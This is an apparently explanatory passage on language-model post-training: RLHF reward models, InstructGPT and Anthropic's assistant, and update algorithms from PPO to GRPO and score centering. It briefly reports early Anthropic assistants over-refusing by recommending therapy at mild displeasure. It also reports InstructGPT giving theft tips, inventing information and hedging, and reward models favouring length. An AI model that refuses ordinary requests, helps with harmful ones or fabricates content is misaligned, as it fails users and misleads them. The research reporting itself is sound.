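| 0.33 / 0.33 / 0.33 | 0.32 | 0.68 |
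| 0.96 / 0.02 / 0.02 | 1.24 | 0.58 |

The even policy has the lower, and so better, score on the supervised measure, although it writes the bad reply a third of the time, while the concentrated policy scores better on the reinforcement learning measure, although it almost never writes the second good reply. A model that could match its target exactly would bring both measures to zero, so the direction matters only when the match is imperfect or training stops early.

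The choice of target is separate from the choice of direction. A developer could sample replies from the reference model, weight each by exp(r/β) and fine-tune on them. *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) shows that this supervised method has the same target, π*, as penalised reinforcement learning, but uses the covering direction. It adds that practical algorithms may not reach π* exactly. Some runs, including those of Shenfeld and colleagues, leave out the penalty, so π* is not their target.

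### What reinforcement learning costs

In supervised fine-tuning the text already exists, so the model can process all the tokens of an example in parallel. In reinforcement learning the model has to write each response one token at a time, and on-policy training needs new responses after every update. *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, cites measurements in which writing responses took roughly 70%, 85% and over 90% of the time for a training step, and reports 49% and 58% in its own tests. Long responses also leave other processors idle. *TAILROLL* (2026) describes a step in which processors that had finished early waited for the longest response, which was done after 94 seconds. Across its tests, idle time made up 17% to 57% of the processor time set aside for writing responses.

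In reinforcement learning, each response yields one score. *LoRA Without Regret*, from the AI company Thinking Machines, estimates that this score provides about one bit of information, whereas in supervised fine-tuning the information grows with the number of tokens. With responses of thousands of tokens, reinforcement learning gets about 1,000 times less information per token. One of the company's mathematics runs used about 10,000 problems with 32 responses each. At one bit per response, that is about 320,000 bits, or 40 kilobytes. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026) notes that a single score can follow hundreds of thousands of tokens, and calls the method's success puzzling.

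Reinforcement learning may work with little information partly because that information is relevant. In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) argue that an example doesn't indicate which of its features matter, so supervised fine-tuning has to store the incidental ones too, whereas a reward correlates only with what affects success. They tested this by training just 13 parameters of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on school mathematics problems. Reinforcement learning raised the model's accuracy from 76% to 91%, and supervised fine-tuning raised it to 83%. With 120 parameters, accuracy reached 95% and 84% respectively. Supervised fine-tuning worked best with at least a million parameters. Morris and colleagues caution that Qwen may have seen similar problems in pretraining, in which case the tiny update would mostly bring out an existing ability.

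Reinforcement learning also can't reward a response the model never produces. If every sampled response to a prompt gets the same score, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that prompt. *Knapsack RL* (2025) calculates that with pass-or-fail scores and a 50% success rate, it takes three samples on average to get both a success and a failure. At a 1% success rate, it takes about 100 on average, and 229 to have a 90% chance of getting both.

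In *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?*, Prakash and Buvanesh (2025) trained a small Qwen model to find a path through a network with ten branches of ten points each, a task on which its success rate started at zero. The four reinforcement learning methods they tried all failed, including three developed for sparse rewards. All four succeeded on a version with three branches of three points, which the model could already solve about 20% of the time. When they added networks with five branches of five points to the training set, an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm eventually taught the model to solve the hard version. Adding networks that were easy in only one respect didn't help. For example, when the added networks had two branches, the model often checked only two branches of the hard ones before answering.

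*Post-Training with Policy Gradients* (2026) gives a theoretical version of this limit. When each response gets only one score, any post-training algorithm may, in the worst case, need exponentially many scores to improve significantly on the base model. Checking the response after every token can avoid this. Supervised examples can also show the model solutions it would not reliably find. The survey *Large Language Model Post-Training* (2026) lists this as one use of off-policy training.

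Even a good response that the model does produce can become less likely during training. Suppose that in the refund case the curt reply had a probability of 0.6 and a reward of 0.8, the best reply had 0.02 and 1.0, and the wrong one had 0.38 and 0. The average update would raise the curt reply's logit by 0.18 and the best reply's by only 0.01. After one full step, the average reward would rise from 0.50 to 0.57, but the best reply's probability would fall from 0.02 to 0.019.

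Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training*, prove that this effect can be extreme. They construct a case where the starting model gives the best response at least one time in six, but REINFORCE makes that response exponentially rare while the average reward keeps rising. Recovery then takes exponentially many steps. This happens even with exact gradients and a KL penalty, because a penalty weak enough to allow a near-optimal policy is too weak to keep the best response from becoming rare early on. They remedy this by repeatedly replacing the reference model with the latest policy, so that the penalty can be strong at every stage while the model still moves far from its starting point over many stages.

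## Training on human preferences to make a model helpful and polite

No program can check whether a reply to an upset customer is tactful, so reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) bases its rewards on people's judgements. Raters compare responses, and a second model, the reward model, learns from their choices to predict how much people would like a new response. OpenAI and Anthropic described assistants trained this way in 2022.

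### Why raters compare responses

A good reply to a customer complaining that a birthday present arrived a day late should apologise without grovelling and offer something useful. Many people would need several drafts to write one, but most can say which of two finished replies they would rather receive. Comparisons also don't require raters to share a scale. With numerical scores, one rater's 5 out of 7 may be another's 6. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, expected human feedback to be most useful for judgements that people make easily by intuition but would struggle to write down as rules.

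Comparing outputs can still take effort. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang et al., 2020), raters compared summaries of Reddit posts. Before reading the post, they wrote down what each summary seemed to mean, which helped them notice ambiguities. They then recorded their preference and how confident they were in it on a nine-point scale. Researchers who did the same task agreed with one another about 73% of the time. Agreement was about 65% when both summaries came from the same trained model, and about 95% in cases the researchers had discussed.

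### The reward model and the Bradley–Terry loss

A reward model usually starts as a copy of a language model. Developers replace its last layer, which gives every token in the vocabulary a score, with one that gives the whole response a single score, r. They then train it with a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. The formula turns the difference between two scores into the probability that a rater prefers response A to response B:

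P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

If A scores 1.5 and B scores 0.5, the difference is 1 and the probability is 1 / (1 + 0.37), or 73%. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the reward model gave to the rater's actual choice:

loss = −ln P(chosen response preferred to rejected response)

| Difference in scores | Predicted chance that the rater picks the higher-scoring response | Loss if the rater does | Loss if the rater picks the other |
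|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.31 | 1.31 |
| 2 | 88% | 0.13 | 2.13 |
| 3 | 95% | 0.05 | 3.05 |

Each training step raises the chosen response's score and lowers the other's, with a strength equal to 1 minus the predicted probability of that choice. If response A scores 1.5 and response B scores 0.5, the strength is 0.27 when the rater picks A and 0.73 when the rater picks B. The loss depends only on the difference between scores, so adding 100 to every score would not change it. OpenAI's researchers shifted the scores so that the human-written responses averaged zero.

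For InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues had raters rank four to nine responses to each prompt, which produced 6 to 36 pairs per prompt. When they shuffled all the pairs into one dataset, the reward model overfitted after a single pass because the same response appeared in many pairs. Processing all the pairs from a prompt together prevented the overfitting and took less computation. They also split the raters into five groups and trained reward models on the judgements of four groups at a time. These models predicted 72% of the choices made by raters in those four groups and 70% of those made by raters in the fifth. Raters agreed with one another at about the same rate.

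Stiennon and colleagues tested their reward models on summaries that raters had slightly improved. The larger model scored the improved version higher 83% of the time, and other raters preferred it 84% of the time. When the improvement made the summary shorter, these figures fell to 63% and 76%, so the model was biased towards longer summaries. Doubling the number of training comparisons raised reward model accuracy by about 1.1 percentage points, and doubling model size raised it by about 1.8.

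The formula also assumes that each response has the same score for every rater. If half the raters want a brief answer and half want a detailed one, the best fit scores both answers equally, so reinforcement learning does not push the model towards either.

### The full loop

Developers usually begin with supervised fine-tuning, so that the model already writes responses worth comparing. They sample several responses to each prompt, have raters compare them, and train the reward model on the raters' choices. They then run reinforcement learning on a large set of prompts, using the reward model to score the responses. Both OpenAI projects and the Anthropic project used PPO, which limits how far each update can move the model. Raters can then compare the improved model's responses to start another round.

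With π for the policy and ρ for the reference model, the reward for response y to prompt x is:

reward = r(x, y) − β × ln [ π(y | x) / ρ(y | x) ]

InstructGPT set β, the penalty's weight, to 0.02. If the reward model gives a response 2 points and the policy is 1,000 times as likely as the reference model to generate it, the penalty is 0.02 × ln(1,000) ≈ 0.14 and the final reward is 1.86. The average penalty over the policy's responses is β times the KL divergence.

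Bai and colleagues found that for much of training, the gain in reward was roughly proportional to the square root of this divergence, so doubling the gain took about four times the divergence. They explain that for small changes in the policy, the reward changes in proportion to the size of the change, while the divergence grows with the square of that size.

The reward model scores outputs during reinforcement learning, so people don't have to rate each one. In the summarisation project, the policy generated a million summaries during this stage, while raters made only 64,832 comparisons.

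### Summarising Reddit posts

Stiennon and colleagues used 123,169 Reddit posts whose writers had added a summary of 24 to 48 tokens. They fine-tuned models of up to 13 billion parameters to reproduce these summaries, then trained two of the smaller models with human feedback. Raters compared each model's summaries with the writers' own.

Raters preferred the 1.3-billion-parameter feedback model's summaries to those written by Reddit users 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a supervised model ten times as large. The 6.7-billion-parameter feedback model did better still. Its summaries got a perfect score for overall quality 45% of the time, compared with 20% for the supervised model of the same size and 23% for the Reddit users. The biggest improvement was in how much of the important information a summary covered.

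The feedback models wrote longer summaries, which can cover more. Length explained about a third of the gap between the two 6.7-billion-parameter models. After adjusting for length, raters still preferred the feedback model's summaries to the originals about 65% of the time.

The gains carried over to news articles, although the feedback models had trained only on Reddit posts. The larger feedback model did almost as well as a model of the same size trained on news summaries, even though its summaries had about half as many tokens. The process took a lot of computing and labor for 2020. Reinforcement learning for the larger model took the equivalent of about 320 days on a single graphics processor, and raters spent thousands of hours making comparisons.

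### What supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning each gave InstructGPT

InstructGPT applied the same loop to requests from OpenAI's customers. Generating text and brainstorming made up about 57% of these requests. The roughly 40 contractors had to pass a screening test on spotting sensitive content, ranking responses and answering delicate prompts. Each stage used a different set of prompts.

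| Stage | Prompts written by contractors | Prompts from customers | Total | What people did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 11,295 | 1,430 | 12,725 | Wrote a response |
| Reward model | 6,623 | 26,584 | 33,207 | Ranked 4 to 9 responses |
| Reinforcement learning | 0 | 31,144 | 31,144 | Nothing |

During reinforcement learning the model wrote about 256,000 responses, or roughly eight per prompt.

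Ouyang and colleagues tested the models on prompts from customers who had supplied no training data. Even the smallest InstructGPT, with 1.3 billion parameters, won more than half of its comparisons with GPT-3, which has 175 billion. Raters preferred the largest InstructGPT to GPT-3 85% of the time, and to a model of the same size given only supervised fine-tuning 73% of the time, so the later training stages improved the responses in the raters' view.

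They added little to customer-service manners, where supervised fine-tuning had already brought most of the improvement. On other measures the two stages had quite different effects, as these automatic test results for the largest models show:

| Test | GPT-3 | Supervised fine-tuning only | InstructGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| True answers to misleading questions | 28% | 52% | 71% |
| Answers both true and informative | 25% | 27% | 69% |
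| Toxicity when asked to be respectful (0 to 1) | 0.233 | 0.199 | 0.196 |
| Toxicity with no instruction | 0.231 | 0.211 | 0.234 |
| Toxicity when asked to be offensive | 0.285 | 0.256 | 0.400 |

The first two rows come from TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. Supervised fine-tuning made answers true much more often, but many of the extra true answers were uninformative. Nearly all the gain in answers that were both true and informative came from reinforcement learning. The size of this gain depended on the wording of the prompt. With two other wordings, 49% and 32% of InstructGPT's answers were both true and informative, compared with 26% and 21% for the supervised model.

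In the paper's main toxicity result, InstructGPT wrote about 25% fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3 when asked to be respectful. The average scores in the table suggest that supervised fine-tuning produced nearly all of this reduction. Without the request, InstructGPT was about as toxic as GPT-3, and when asked to be offensive, it was much more toxic. Reinforcement learning had made the model better at following instructions, including instructions to be offensive.

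Reinforcement learning seems to have made the model invent information more often. On tasks where the response should use only information in the prompt, InstructGPT made things up 17% of the time and the supervised model 8%, according to OpenAI's published figures. Ouyang and colleagues put InstructGPT's rate at 21%. By these figures, supervised fine-tuning produced all of the improvement over GPT-3, and reinforcement learning undid part of it. Length may be one reason. Half the example responses to contractors' own prompts were no longer than 18 tokens, and a short answer has less room for invention. Raters may have preferred fuller answers despite the extra errors.

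Raters' preferences also affected the model's tone. When asked what happens if someone fires a cannonball straight at a pumpkin at high speed, InstructGPT answered that nobody could accurately predict the result and listed factors such as the ball's weight. Ouyang and colleagues suspect that the reward model learned to favour hedging because they had told raters to reward humility.

These comparisons don't perfectly isolate the effect of reinforcement learning. The supervised model in the tests had trained on the examples for 16 passes. InstructGPT's reinforcement learning started from a different supervised model, which had trained for only two passes, with some pretraining text mixed into its data.

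### Computing costs and losses on standard tests

Supervised fine-tuning of the largest model took 4.9 petaflop/s-days of computing, where one petaflop/s-day is a million billion calculations per second for a day. Reinforcement learning took 60 petaflop/s-days, about 12 times as much, and pretraining GPT-3 took 3,640.

It also made the model worse at some standard tests, an effect researchers call an alignment tax. The scores below are for the largest models, with a few solved examples in the prompt.

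| Test | GPT-3 | Supervised fine-tuning only | Reinforcement learning, no remedy | Reinforcement learning with pretraining text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD v2 (questions about a passage) | 69.8 | 65.9 | 52.0 | 69.9 |
| DROP (reasoning about a passage) | 35.3 | 35.9 | 27.8 | 33.3 |
| French-to-English translation | 39.9 | 35.1 | 26.6 | 36.8 |
| HellaSwag (choosing a sensible continuation) | 79.1 | 74.1 | 75.9 | 82.0 |

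The remedy was to continue some pretraining during reinforcement learning. Each update combined the reinforcement learning gradient with a next-token prediction gradient on text from GPT-3's pretraining data, using eight pretraining examples for every response. The final InstructGPT models used this method, which roughly doubled the training time but recovered most of the lost performance, and raters liked the responses about as much as before. Strengthening the KL penalty would have been simpler, but in tests on the smallest model, even a penalty 100 times as strong didn't restore the scores, and it greatly reduced the reward.

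### Anthropic's assistant and the tension between helping and refusing

InstructGPT usually did what the user asked, even when the request was harmful. When asked how to steal from a grocery store without getting caught, it offered tips. It did this because OpenAI had raters put helpfulness first in the training data. Bai and colleagues at Anthropic tried to train a 52-billion-parameter model to be both helpful and harmless.

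Crowdworkers chatted with the model and saw two possible responses at each turn. In one version of the task, they asked for help and picked the more helpful and honest response. In the other, they tried to provoke bad behaviour, a practice called red-teaming, and picked the more harmful response. The main dataset had about 96,000 comparisons of the first kind and 44,000 of the second. Anthropic started from a model trained to behave as if its prompt always included examples of good conversations, and skipped supervised fine-tuning on human-written answers.

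Helpfulness and harmlessness conflicted. A reward model trained only on helpfulness comparisons did much worse than chance at picking the less harmful response, and one trained only on red-teaming comparisons did much worse than chance at picking the more helpful one. Training on both kinds of comparisons worked, especially for large models. Making harmlessness count ten times as much in the loss reduced accuracy on helpfulness by 7.4% for the smallest model, with 13 million parameters, but by only 1.5% for the largest.

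Some early versions of the assistant overreacted to almost any sensitive message in the same way, recommending therapy or other professional help if a user expressed the slightest displeasure. Bai and colleagues concluded that they had trained them too much on harmlessness and not enough on helpfulness. A reply such as "I can't answer that" scores very well on a harmful prompt, and it is easy to learn because the model only has to recognise such prompts.

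The design of the red-teaming task made this worse. Crowdworkers picked the more harmful response at every turn, so the conversations became more and more harmful, and the data contained few examples of a skilful reply to a harmful request. Bai and colleagues wanted a model that explains why a request is harmful and perhaps talks the user out of it, which they called a "hostage negotiator". They partly fixed the problem by using more helpfulness prompts in reinforcement learning, and recommended that crowdworkers pick the best response to harmful requests too.

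The final assistant was much harder to provoke than a version trained only for helpfulness, and still very helpful. Crowdworkers preferred its responses to those of professional writers about 57% of the time, though Bai and colleagues caution that many of the writers' prompts were easy. Their crowdworkers agreed with Anthropic's researchers only 63% of the time and often chose responses with broken web links.

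Unlike InstructGPT, the larger Anthropic models showed no overall alignment tax. After reinforcement learning, the models with 13 and 52 billion parameters did better on a set of standard tests when the prompt had no examples, and as well as before when it had some. Smaller models did worse than before.

### How much of the gain comes from the algorithm?

In the two OpenAI projects, models trained with reinforcement learning beat models trained only on examples. But the reinforcement learning models were also trained using more human data, which may explain part of their advantage.

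In the summarisation project, the supervised models learned from summaries that Reddit users had attached to their posts. The feedback models learned from the same summaries, and then from thousands of hours of careful judgements by paid raters. Stiennon and colleagues acknowledge that in a fair test, raters would have spent the same amount of time writing excellent summaries for supervised fine-tuning, but they considered this too expensive.

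InstructGPT has a similar problem. Contractors wrote 89% of the prompts for supervised fine-tuning, but customers supplied 80% of the prompts for the reward model and all of those for reinforcement learning. The test prompts came from customers too, so the later stages trained on material much closer to the test. The source of the data clearly mattered in supervised fine-tuning. Ouyang and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3 on about a million examples from each of two public collections of language tasks, FLAN and T0. Raters preferred the FLAN model to the one fine-tuned on InstructGPT's 13,000 examples only 30% of the time, and the T0 model only 27% of the time.

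Bai and colleagues showed that new comparisons can improve a model even when the algorithm stays the same. They ran reinforcement learning twice with identical settings and about 44,000 comparisons each time. In the first run, all the comparisons used responses from the starting model. In the second, a third used responses from that model, a third from a version that picked the best of several responses, and a third from models that had already been through reinforcement learning. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the model from the second run. Later responses are better, so comparing them teaches the reward model to distinguish good responses from very good ones.

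The comparisons can also improve a model's output without reinforcement learning. Stiennon and colleagues had a supervised model write many summaries of a post and kept the one that the reward model scored highest. Raters preferred these summaries. When the researchers instead selected summaries by ROUGE, an automatic measure of word overlap with a human-written summary, quality peaked sooner and at a much lower level, so the gain depended on the human judgements used to train the reward model. Bai and colleagues suggest that much of what reinforcement learning does may resemble this kind of selection.

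The evidence supports the combination of comparing a model's own responses and training on the results, but it doesn't show that PPO in particular was necessary. Some method beyond ordinary supervised training is still needed, because the supervised loss can't use a judgement that one response is worse than another.

Observers have also attributed behaviour to RLHF that had another cause. A post on the forum LessWrong described "mode collapse", a tendency to give nearly the same answer every time, in OpenAI's model text-davinci-002, and its title attributed this to RLHF. *Update to Mysteries of mode collapse* reported evidence from several credible sources that OpenAI had not used RLHF on that model.

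### Human preferences in 2025 and 2026

Human preference data is still central to post-training, according to *Who's in Charge?* (2026), but developers now often add synthetic data generated from written descriptions of how the model should behave. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) calls RLHF the dominant technique for aligning pretrained models with human goals. Newer methods such as direct preference optimization (DPO) drop the reward model but still train on comparisons.

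*What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) also finds that most providers depend heavily on RLHF and disclose little about how they use it. Its first criticism of RLHF is about whose feedback developers use. The early groups of raters were small, and at one point about 20 crowdworkers had supplied some 80% of Anthropic's data. Of the 19 InstructGPT raters who answered a survey, three quarters were under 35, and the largest national groups were Filipino and Bangladeshi, at 22% each.

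Raters also judge a response soon after reading it. *Who's in Charge?* warns that most preference datasets capture such short-term preferences, so a model that scores well on them may not serve its users' long-term interests.

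## The algorithms that carry out the update, from PPO to GRPO

Plain REINFORCE gives the right update on average, but a single update can be far off. Suppose a model solves a problem one time in four and eight responses are sampled. On average two will be correct, but about one batch in ten will have none (0.75⁸ = 0.10), leaving the model no correct answer to learn from. Lambert notes that updates are noisier when most rewards are 0 or 1 than when they cluster closely. Later algorithms differ mainly in how they estimate the advantage and how they limit the amount one batch of responses can change the model.

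### PPO and its four models

John Schulman and colleagues at OpenAI published proximal policy optimization (PPO) in 2017, before anyone used it on large language models. Because writing responses is slow, developers often take several gradient steps on each batch. After the first step, the model is no longer quite the one that wrote the responses. PPO therefore calculates a ratio for each token:

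ratio = probability under the current policy / probability under the policy that wrote the response

If a token's probability has risen from 0.2 to 0.3, the ratio is 1.5. PPO then maximises the smaller of two quantities, where A is the token's advantage:

min(ratio × A, clipped ratio × A)

The clipped ratio stays within a fixed range, typically 0.8 to 1.2. With a ratio of 1.5 and an advantage of +1, the two quantities are 1.5 and 1.2, so the objective is the smaller, 1.2. Making the token even more likely wouldn't change the objective, so PPO doesn't raise its probability further. With an advantage of −1, the quantities are −1.5 and −1.2, so the objective is −1.5. PPO still lowers the token's probability in this case, because it has risen despite the negative advantage.

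| Ratio | Positive advantage | Negative advantage |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Push up | No push |
| 1.0 | Push up | Push down |
| 1.5 | No push | Push down |

Clipping has no effect on the first step of a batch, when every ratio is 1. Clipping compares the model with the policy that generated the current batch, while the KL penalty compares the model with the reference model.

To estimate the advantage, PPO trains a second network, the value network, which is usually another copy of the language model. At each token, it predicts the final reward from the text so far. Suppose it predicts 0.8 until the model writes a wrong digit, then 0.1, and the final reward is 0. If PPO calculates the advantage as the change in the prediction, the wrong digit gets −0.7 and the tokens before it get about 0. If it instead subtracts the prediction from the final reward, the digit and the good tokens before it all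 get −0.8.

The change in the prediction is less noisy than the final reward and assigns credit more precisely, but it is wrong whenever the value network is wrong. PPO blends the two with a setting called λ, where 0 uses only the change in the prediction and 1 uses only the final reward. Lambert gives 0.95 as a common default.

PPO's main practical drawback is its high memory use. When training on human preferences, it needs the policy, the value network, the reward model and the reference model, and it updates the first two throughout the run.

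### Leaving out the value network

Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues (2024), in *Back to Basics*, argued that PPO solves problems that language models mostly don't have. It was designed for systems that start from random behaviour, where noisy updates can be destructive, but a fine-tuned language model already concentrates its probability on a few sensible tokens at each step. The reward model also scores only the complete response, so there are no intermediate rewards for a value network to take into account.

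Their experiments with PPO supported this. Reward was highest with λ at 1, where the value network has the least influence, and fell steadily as they lowered λ. Clipping affected less than 5% of the loss on average, and turning it off slightly improved the results.

They recommended REINFORCE leave-one-out (RLOO), which samples several responses to each prompt and compares each response's reward with a baseline, the average reward of the others. If four responses score 1, 0, 0 and 0, the first has a baseline of 0 and an advantage of +1, while the rest each have a baseline of 1/3 and an advantage of −1/3. Leaving a response's own reward out of its baseline keeps the gradient estimate correct on average.

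The researchers trained models with about 7 billion parameters on Reddit summaries and on Anthropic's dialogue data. The table shows how often GPT-4 chose the models' responses over the reference responses in the datasets.

| Method | Summaries (Pythia) | Dialogue (Pythia) | Dialogue (Llama) |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLOO, four samples | 77.9% | 43.7% | 64.1% |
| Fine-tuning on the best of four samples | 73.2% | 42.1% | 63.3% |
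| REINFORCE with a moving-average baseline | 70.7% | 37.9% | 55.3% |
| PPO | 67.6% | 29.2% | 32.0% |

RLOO also made better use of its samples than fine-tuning on only the best sample for each prompt, which discards the rest. With two samples per prompt, RLOO roughly matched or beat that method with four.

PPO's results may partly reflect poor tuning. On the Llama dialogue task, its responses averaged 16.5 tokens, compared with 60.6 for RLOO. PPO also did worse than direct preference optimization (DPO), whereas *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) cites a study in which carefully tuned PPO did better than DPO. The case that the value network is unnecessary is therefore stronger than the case that PPO performs poorly.

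### GRPO and a group of eight

The Chinese company DeepSeek introduced group relative policy optimization (GRPO) in 2024 and later used it to train its reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. GRPO also drops the value network and compares several responses to the same prompt:

advantage = (reward − group's average reward) / group's standard deviation

Suppose a program checks eight answers to a mathematics problem and finds two correct. If a correct answer earns a reward of 1 and a wrong one earns 0, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75) = 0.433. Each correct answer then has an advantage of (1 − 0.25) / 0.433 = +1.73, and each wrong one has an advantage of (0 − 0.25) / 0.433 = −0.58. GRPO assigns an answer's advantage to every token in it, then applies PPO's ratio and clipping.

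If all eight answers in a group are correct, or all eight are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model still learns nothing from that group. DAPO, a 2025 variant of GRPO, uses dynamic sampling, which discards such groups and draws more prompts until every group in a full batch has both correct and wrong answers.

*Difficulty-Estimated Policy Optimization* (2026) points out that GRPO needs only the policy and the reference model when a program checks the answers. Many developers of reasoning models also turn off the KL penalty, which removes the need for a reference model. But *Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models* (2026) shows that generating the responses is the main bottleneck in GRPO, as it is in PPO.

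Larger groups give a better estimate of the average and are more likely to contain a rare success. *IsoCompute Playbook* (2026) varied the group size from 16 to 256 and found that larger groups gave better results as the computing budget grew. The same was true of PPO on hard problems, so the benefit doesn't depend on GRPO's way of calculating the advantage.

### Biases in GRPO and how later versions fix them

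Dividing by the standard deviation gives extra weight to problems that the model almost always or almost never solves. With one correct answer in eight, the standard deviation is 0.33, so the division multiplies the advantages by about 3. With four correct, it is 0.5, so the division only doubles them. Dr. GRPO, short for "GRPO Done Right", leaves out this division, which makes its advantages the same as RLOO's apart from a constant factor. In the group with two correct answers, a correct response gets 0.75 under Dr. GRPO and 1 − 1/7 = 0.86 under RLOO, which is larger by a factor of 8/7. Lambert cautions that leaving out the division has a drawback, since a problem with a single correct answer may be the kind the model most needs to learn from.

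GRPO also divides each response's loss by the response's length. It therefore penalizes each token of a 1,000-token wrong answer a tenth as much as each token of a 100-token wrong answer, which can encourage long wrong answers. Dr. GRPO divides by the same constant for every response, usually the maximum length, so all tokens count equally.

Another problem is that clipping slows the learning of unlikely tokens. A token with a probability of 0.01 reaches the 1.2 limit at 0.012, after which that batch stops raising its probability. If the token starts a rare but useful line of reasoning, the model learns that reasoning slowly. The ratios of single tokens are also unstable in mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token.

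Group sequence policy optimization (GSPO), from Alibaba's Qwen team, uses one ratio for the whole response, the geometric mean of its token ratios. If one token in a 1,000-token response has a ratio of 1.4 and the rest have a ratio of 1, the response's ratio is about 1.0003. GSPO's limits, about 0.9997 and 1.0004, are much tighter than PPO's, but this response is within them, so all its tokens contribute to the update. PPO would have dropped the token with the 1.4 ratio if its advantage was positive.

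CISPO, from the Chinese company MiniMax, keeps a ratio for each token but uses it only as a capped weight. With a cap of 2, a token with a ratio of 3 still contributes to the update, with a weight of 2.

### When one system writes and another learns

Lambert writes in *From Classical RL to Frontier LLMs* (2026) that reinforcement learning at the frontier is mostly a problem of engineering, stability and throughput. In *Asynchronous RLHF* (2024), Noukhovitch, Huang and colleagues proposed having some processors write responses while others train on those already finished, so that processors don't sit idle waiting for the longest responses. The processors that write responses receive the new weights periodically.

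*Relax* (Zhang, Ning and colleagues, 2026) describes a training system with a setting for how out of date the responses may be. For a 4-billion-parameter model, fully asynchronous training was 1.76 times as fast as alternating between writing responses and learning from them on the same processors. For a 30-billion-parameter model, it was twice as fast. All modes reached the same reward.

The drawback is that the responses are slightly off-policy. Agent tasks can take anywhere from minutes to days, so a single batch can contain text from several versions of the model. Even with identical weights, the software that writes responses (the sampler) and the software that calculates updates (the trainer) can give a token different probabilities, because they round numbers differently or add them in a different order. *Score Centering Stabilizes Off-policy Reinforcement Learning* (Marek and Ryabinin,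 2026) gives an example in a 4-bit number format, where (0.5 + 0.5) + 2 equals 3 but 0.5 + (0.5 + 2) equals 2.

In theory, the program could correct for this exactly by weighting each response by its probability under the trainer divided by its probability under the sampler. But if the trainer's probabilities were 0.1% higher than the sampler's for every token, a 10,000-token response would get a weight of about 22,000 and outweigh the rest of the batch. Truncated importance sampling instead weights each token separately and caps the weight, often at 2. The cap limits the noise but leaves the average update slightly wrong. Lambert reports that the major open-source training frameworks have adopted this method.

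### Score centering

Small rounding differences between the sampler and the trainer can make reinforcement learning fail, even though supervised fine-tuning works well on text from a completely different model. Marek and Ryabinin explain why with a case where every response gets a reward of 1, so the model should learn nothing. Suppose that at some point in a response, the sampler gives token A a probability of 0.6 and token B 0.4, while the trainer gives each 0.5. Sampling A pushes A's logit by +0.5, and sampling B pushes it by −0.5. The average push is 0.6 × 0.5 − 0.4 × 0.5 = +0.1, so the trainer's probabilities move towards the sampler's even though the reward is always the same.

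They call this push drift. In supervised fine-tuning, such a push is harmless because the examples stay the same and the model settles once it matches them. In reinforcement learning, the sampler receives the trainer's new weights and adds its own error again, so the trainer's target keeps moving.

Their experiment on arithmetic puzzles with a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen model fits this account. Training on a fixed set of responses was stable only with rewards of 1 and 0, the setting closest to supervised fine-tuning. When a slightly altered sampler generated new responses, those rewards were the least stable of the three types tested.

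Subtracting the group's average reward reduces drift but doesn't remove it. When a solution starts well, its chance of success is above average, so the expected advantage from that point on is positive and the trainer again moves towards the sampler.

Score centering subtracts the average push itself. In the example, A's logit gets 0.5 − 0.1 = +0.4 when the program samples A and −0.5 − 0.1 = −0.6 when it samples B. The average is now 0.6 × 0.4 − 0.4 × 0.6 = 0. Calculating the average push exactly would require storing the sampler's probability for every token in the vocabulary, about 20 terabytes for 1,024 long responses. Marek and Ryabinin stored probabilities for only the 128 most likely tokens at each position and estimated the rest, which worked as well in their tests and added less than 1% to the running time.

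They compared corrections on a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model learning mathematics, using the same basic algorithm and storing the sampler's numbers with less and less precision. With mild rounding, training was stable without any correction and reached 58% accuracy on the training problems. With harsher rounding, uncorrected training collapsed within 200 steps, while score centering reached 52% and truncated importance sampling 51%. In the harshest test, score centering reached 30% and truncated importance sampling 12%, and every other method ended below 5%.

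Marek and Ryabinin deliberately made the mismatch severe to simulate longer runs with milder errors, so the gaps may be smaller in ordinary training. In a separate test on a small model, they updated the sampler only every 64 steps, and combining score centering with capped or filtered importance weights worked best. Lambert writes that many frontier laboratories have quietly reported using score centering.

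Score centering can still fail when the trainer moves far from the sampler. A token's advantage depends on how the older policy would have finished the response, and the current model might finish it differently. In *Regularized Score Centering*, Bai, Ye and colleagues (2026) add a KL penalty that keeps the trainer close to the policy that generated the data, rather than to the original reference model. Combined with truncated importance sampling, this gave the best final results on all six agent tasks they tested, including a 14.3% improvement over score centering on AppWorld, a test of tool use.

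### How much the choice of algorithm matters

The data and the reward probably matter more than the choice among these algorithms, as long as training stays stable. No developer appears to have published a controlled comparison on a frontier-scale model, so the evidence comes from smaller models.

*Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* (Li, 2026) is the broadest comparison, with about 240 training runs on Qwen models of 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. On school mathematics problems, the 1.5-billion-parameter model scored 58.0% with a version of GRPO, 54.4% with supervised fine-tuning and 49.1% with DPO. On a harder mathematics test, five methods scored within 0.54 points of one another. Li estimates that model size affected scores by about 50 points, the type of training by about 10 and the exact loss function by about 1.

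These estimates call for some caution. The 3-billion-parameter model scored 10.7% before training when answers had to be in the right format, but 62.9% under lenient marking, so part of the apparent effect of size comes from formatting. The one-point figure for the loss function also comes mainly from variants of DPO. The gaps were much larger among the online algorithms, which train on newly sampled responses. GSPO scored 39.6% and CISPO 5.2%. Li calls the CISPO result a pathological failure, but MiniMax had already trained a large reasoning model with CISPO, so the failure was probably due more to the settings than to the method.

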